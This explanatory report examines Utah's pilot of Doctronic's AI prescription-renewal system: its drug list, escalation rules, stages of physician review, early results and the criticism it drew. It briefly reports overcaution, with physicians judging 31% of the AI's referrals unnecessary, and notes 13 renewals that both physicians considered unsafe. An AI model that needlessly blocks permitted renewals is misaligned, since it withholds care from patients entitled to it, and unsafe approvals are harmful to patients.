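The agreement lists about 190 permitted drugs, including common treatments for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

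The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors adjust with blood tests. The original list also included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that the office proposed removing in a May memo. In that memo, the office also proposed requiring recent blood tests before the AI could renew the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the diuretic chlorthalidone.

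A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI checks the name and the prescription, then looks in Surescripts for a more recent one. It asks the patient what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests that are due. If it approves the renewal, it sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy.

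Several things send the request to a physician instead:

- Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The patient's answers conflict, or suggest a complication from the medicine.
- The case is complex or falls outside the guidelines.
- The patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

These rules resemble hospitals' built-in safeguards, including a closed list of drugs and a check on the reason for treatment. They are well suited to preventing tenfold errors and invented drugs, since the AI is supposed to copy an existing prescription. The bigger danger in a renewal is that the existing prescription is no longer right for the patient.

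Ibuprofen is on Utah's list, though methotrexate isn't. If the woman with rheumatoid arthritis asked for more ibuprofen, Surescripts should show that she takes methotrexate, and the AI could ask about her blood tests. But it couldn't find out from Surescripts that her latest test showed failing kidneys. A dispensing record also doesn't reliably show that a doctor has told a patient to stop a drug. The office acknowledges both gaps in its memo.

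It still decided not to require access to patients' full records. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. One argument was that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record mattered most. That is hard to reconcile with the blood tests it wanted for apixaban and chlorthalidone a few pages later.

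### What the first results show

Under the agreement, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) instead describes the first stage as 250 requests for each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in the first stage seven months after its launch, so the early results don't show how the AI performs without a doctor.

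In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, the company's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals.

Doctronic has also publicised a 97% rate of agreement between its AI and doctors. That figure counts every renewal that either of two physicians found appropriate. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and were reviewing decisions that the AI had already made, so theirs was a primed check.

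From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to later figures that journalists obtained from the state and Nonalgorithmic summarised. That is about a quarter, compared with 72% in the earlier results, perhaps because many people gave up or asked for drugs that weren't on the list. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state.

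Doctronic reports no adverse events, but with fewer than 600 renewals, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, updated about three months after the launch, also reported no serious incidents. The page summarises Doctronic's own analysis, which rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

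### The argument over the pilot

Supporters argue that the alternative is often no medicine at all. The state's AI office cites estimates in its memo that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed, and that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including its cost. A renewal through Doctronic costs $4 and can take minutes.

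The office also points out that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics suggest. A covering doctor may approve a queue of them without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the last quantity dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. This is a good reason to compare the AI with real practice instead of an ideal appointment. But an emergency refill is a temporary measure, while Doctronic can renew a long-term medicine for 90 days, and the office concedes that up-to-date information matters most in long-term illness.

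In April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began, and described the failure to consult them as a major concern. They wrote that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported them.

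The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They also invited the board to help review the pilot's data and future proposals. But physician review in the first stage doesn't show that renewals will be safe once physicians stop approving each one in advance. The American College of Physicians (ACP) expressed concern about that step in a joint letter to the board's chair, arguing that agreement between the AI and physicians doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone.

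The most specific criticism concerns missing information. In an August article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Nikhil Jaiswal and colleagues wrote that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They also found it unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees and required individual arbitration, although the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. In May, the AI office had proposed that the company drop its malpractice waiver and stop applying the damages cap to renewals under the pilot.

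National oversight is limited. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In the Utah Medical Board's June *Meeting Minutes* (2026), a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards explains that the federation's guidance covers AI as a tool for clinicians, not AI acting on its own.

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah approved three more pilots in October, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. In one of them, an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). First prescriptions lack one of the protections that Doctronic's renewals have, because the software has no earlier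 clinician's decision to copy.
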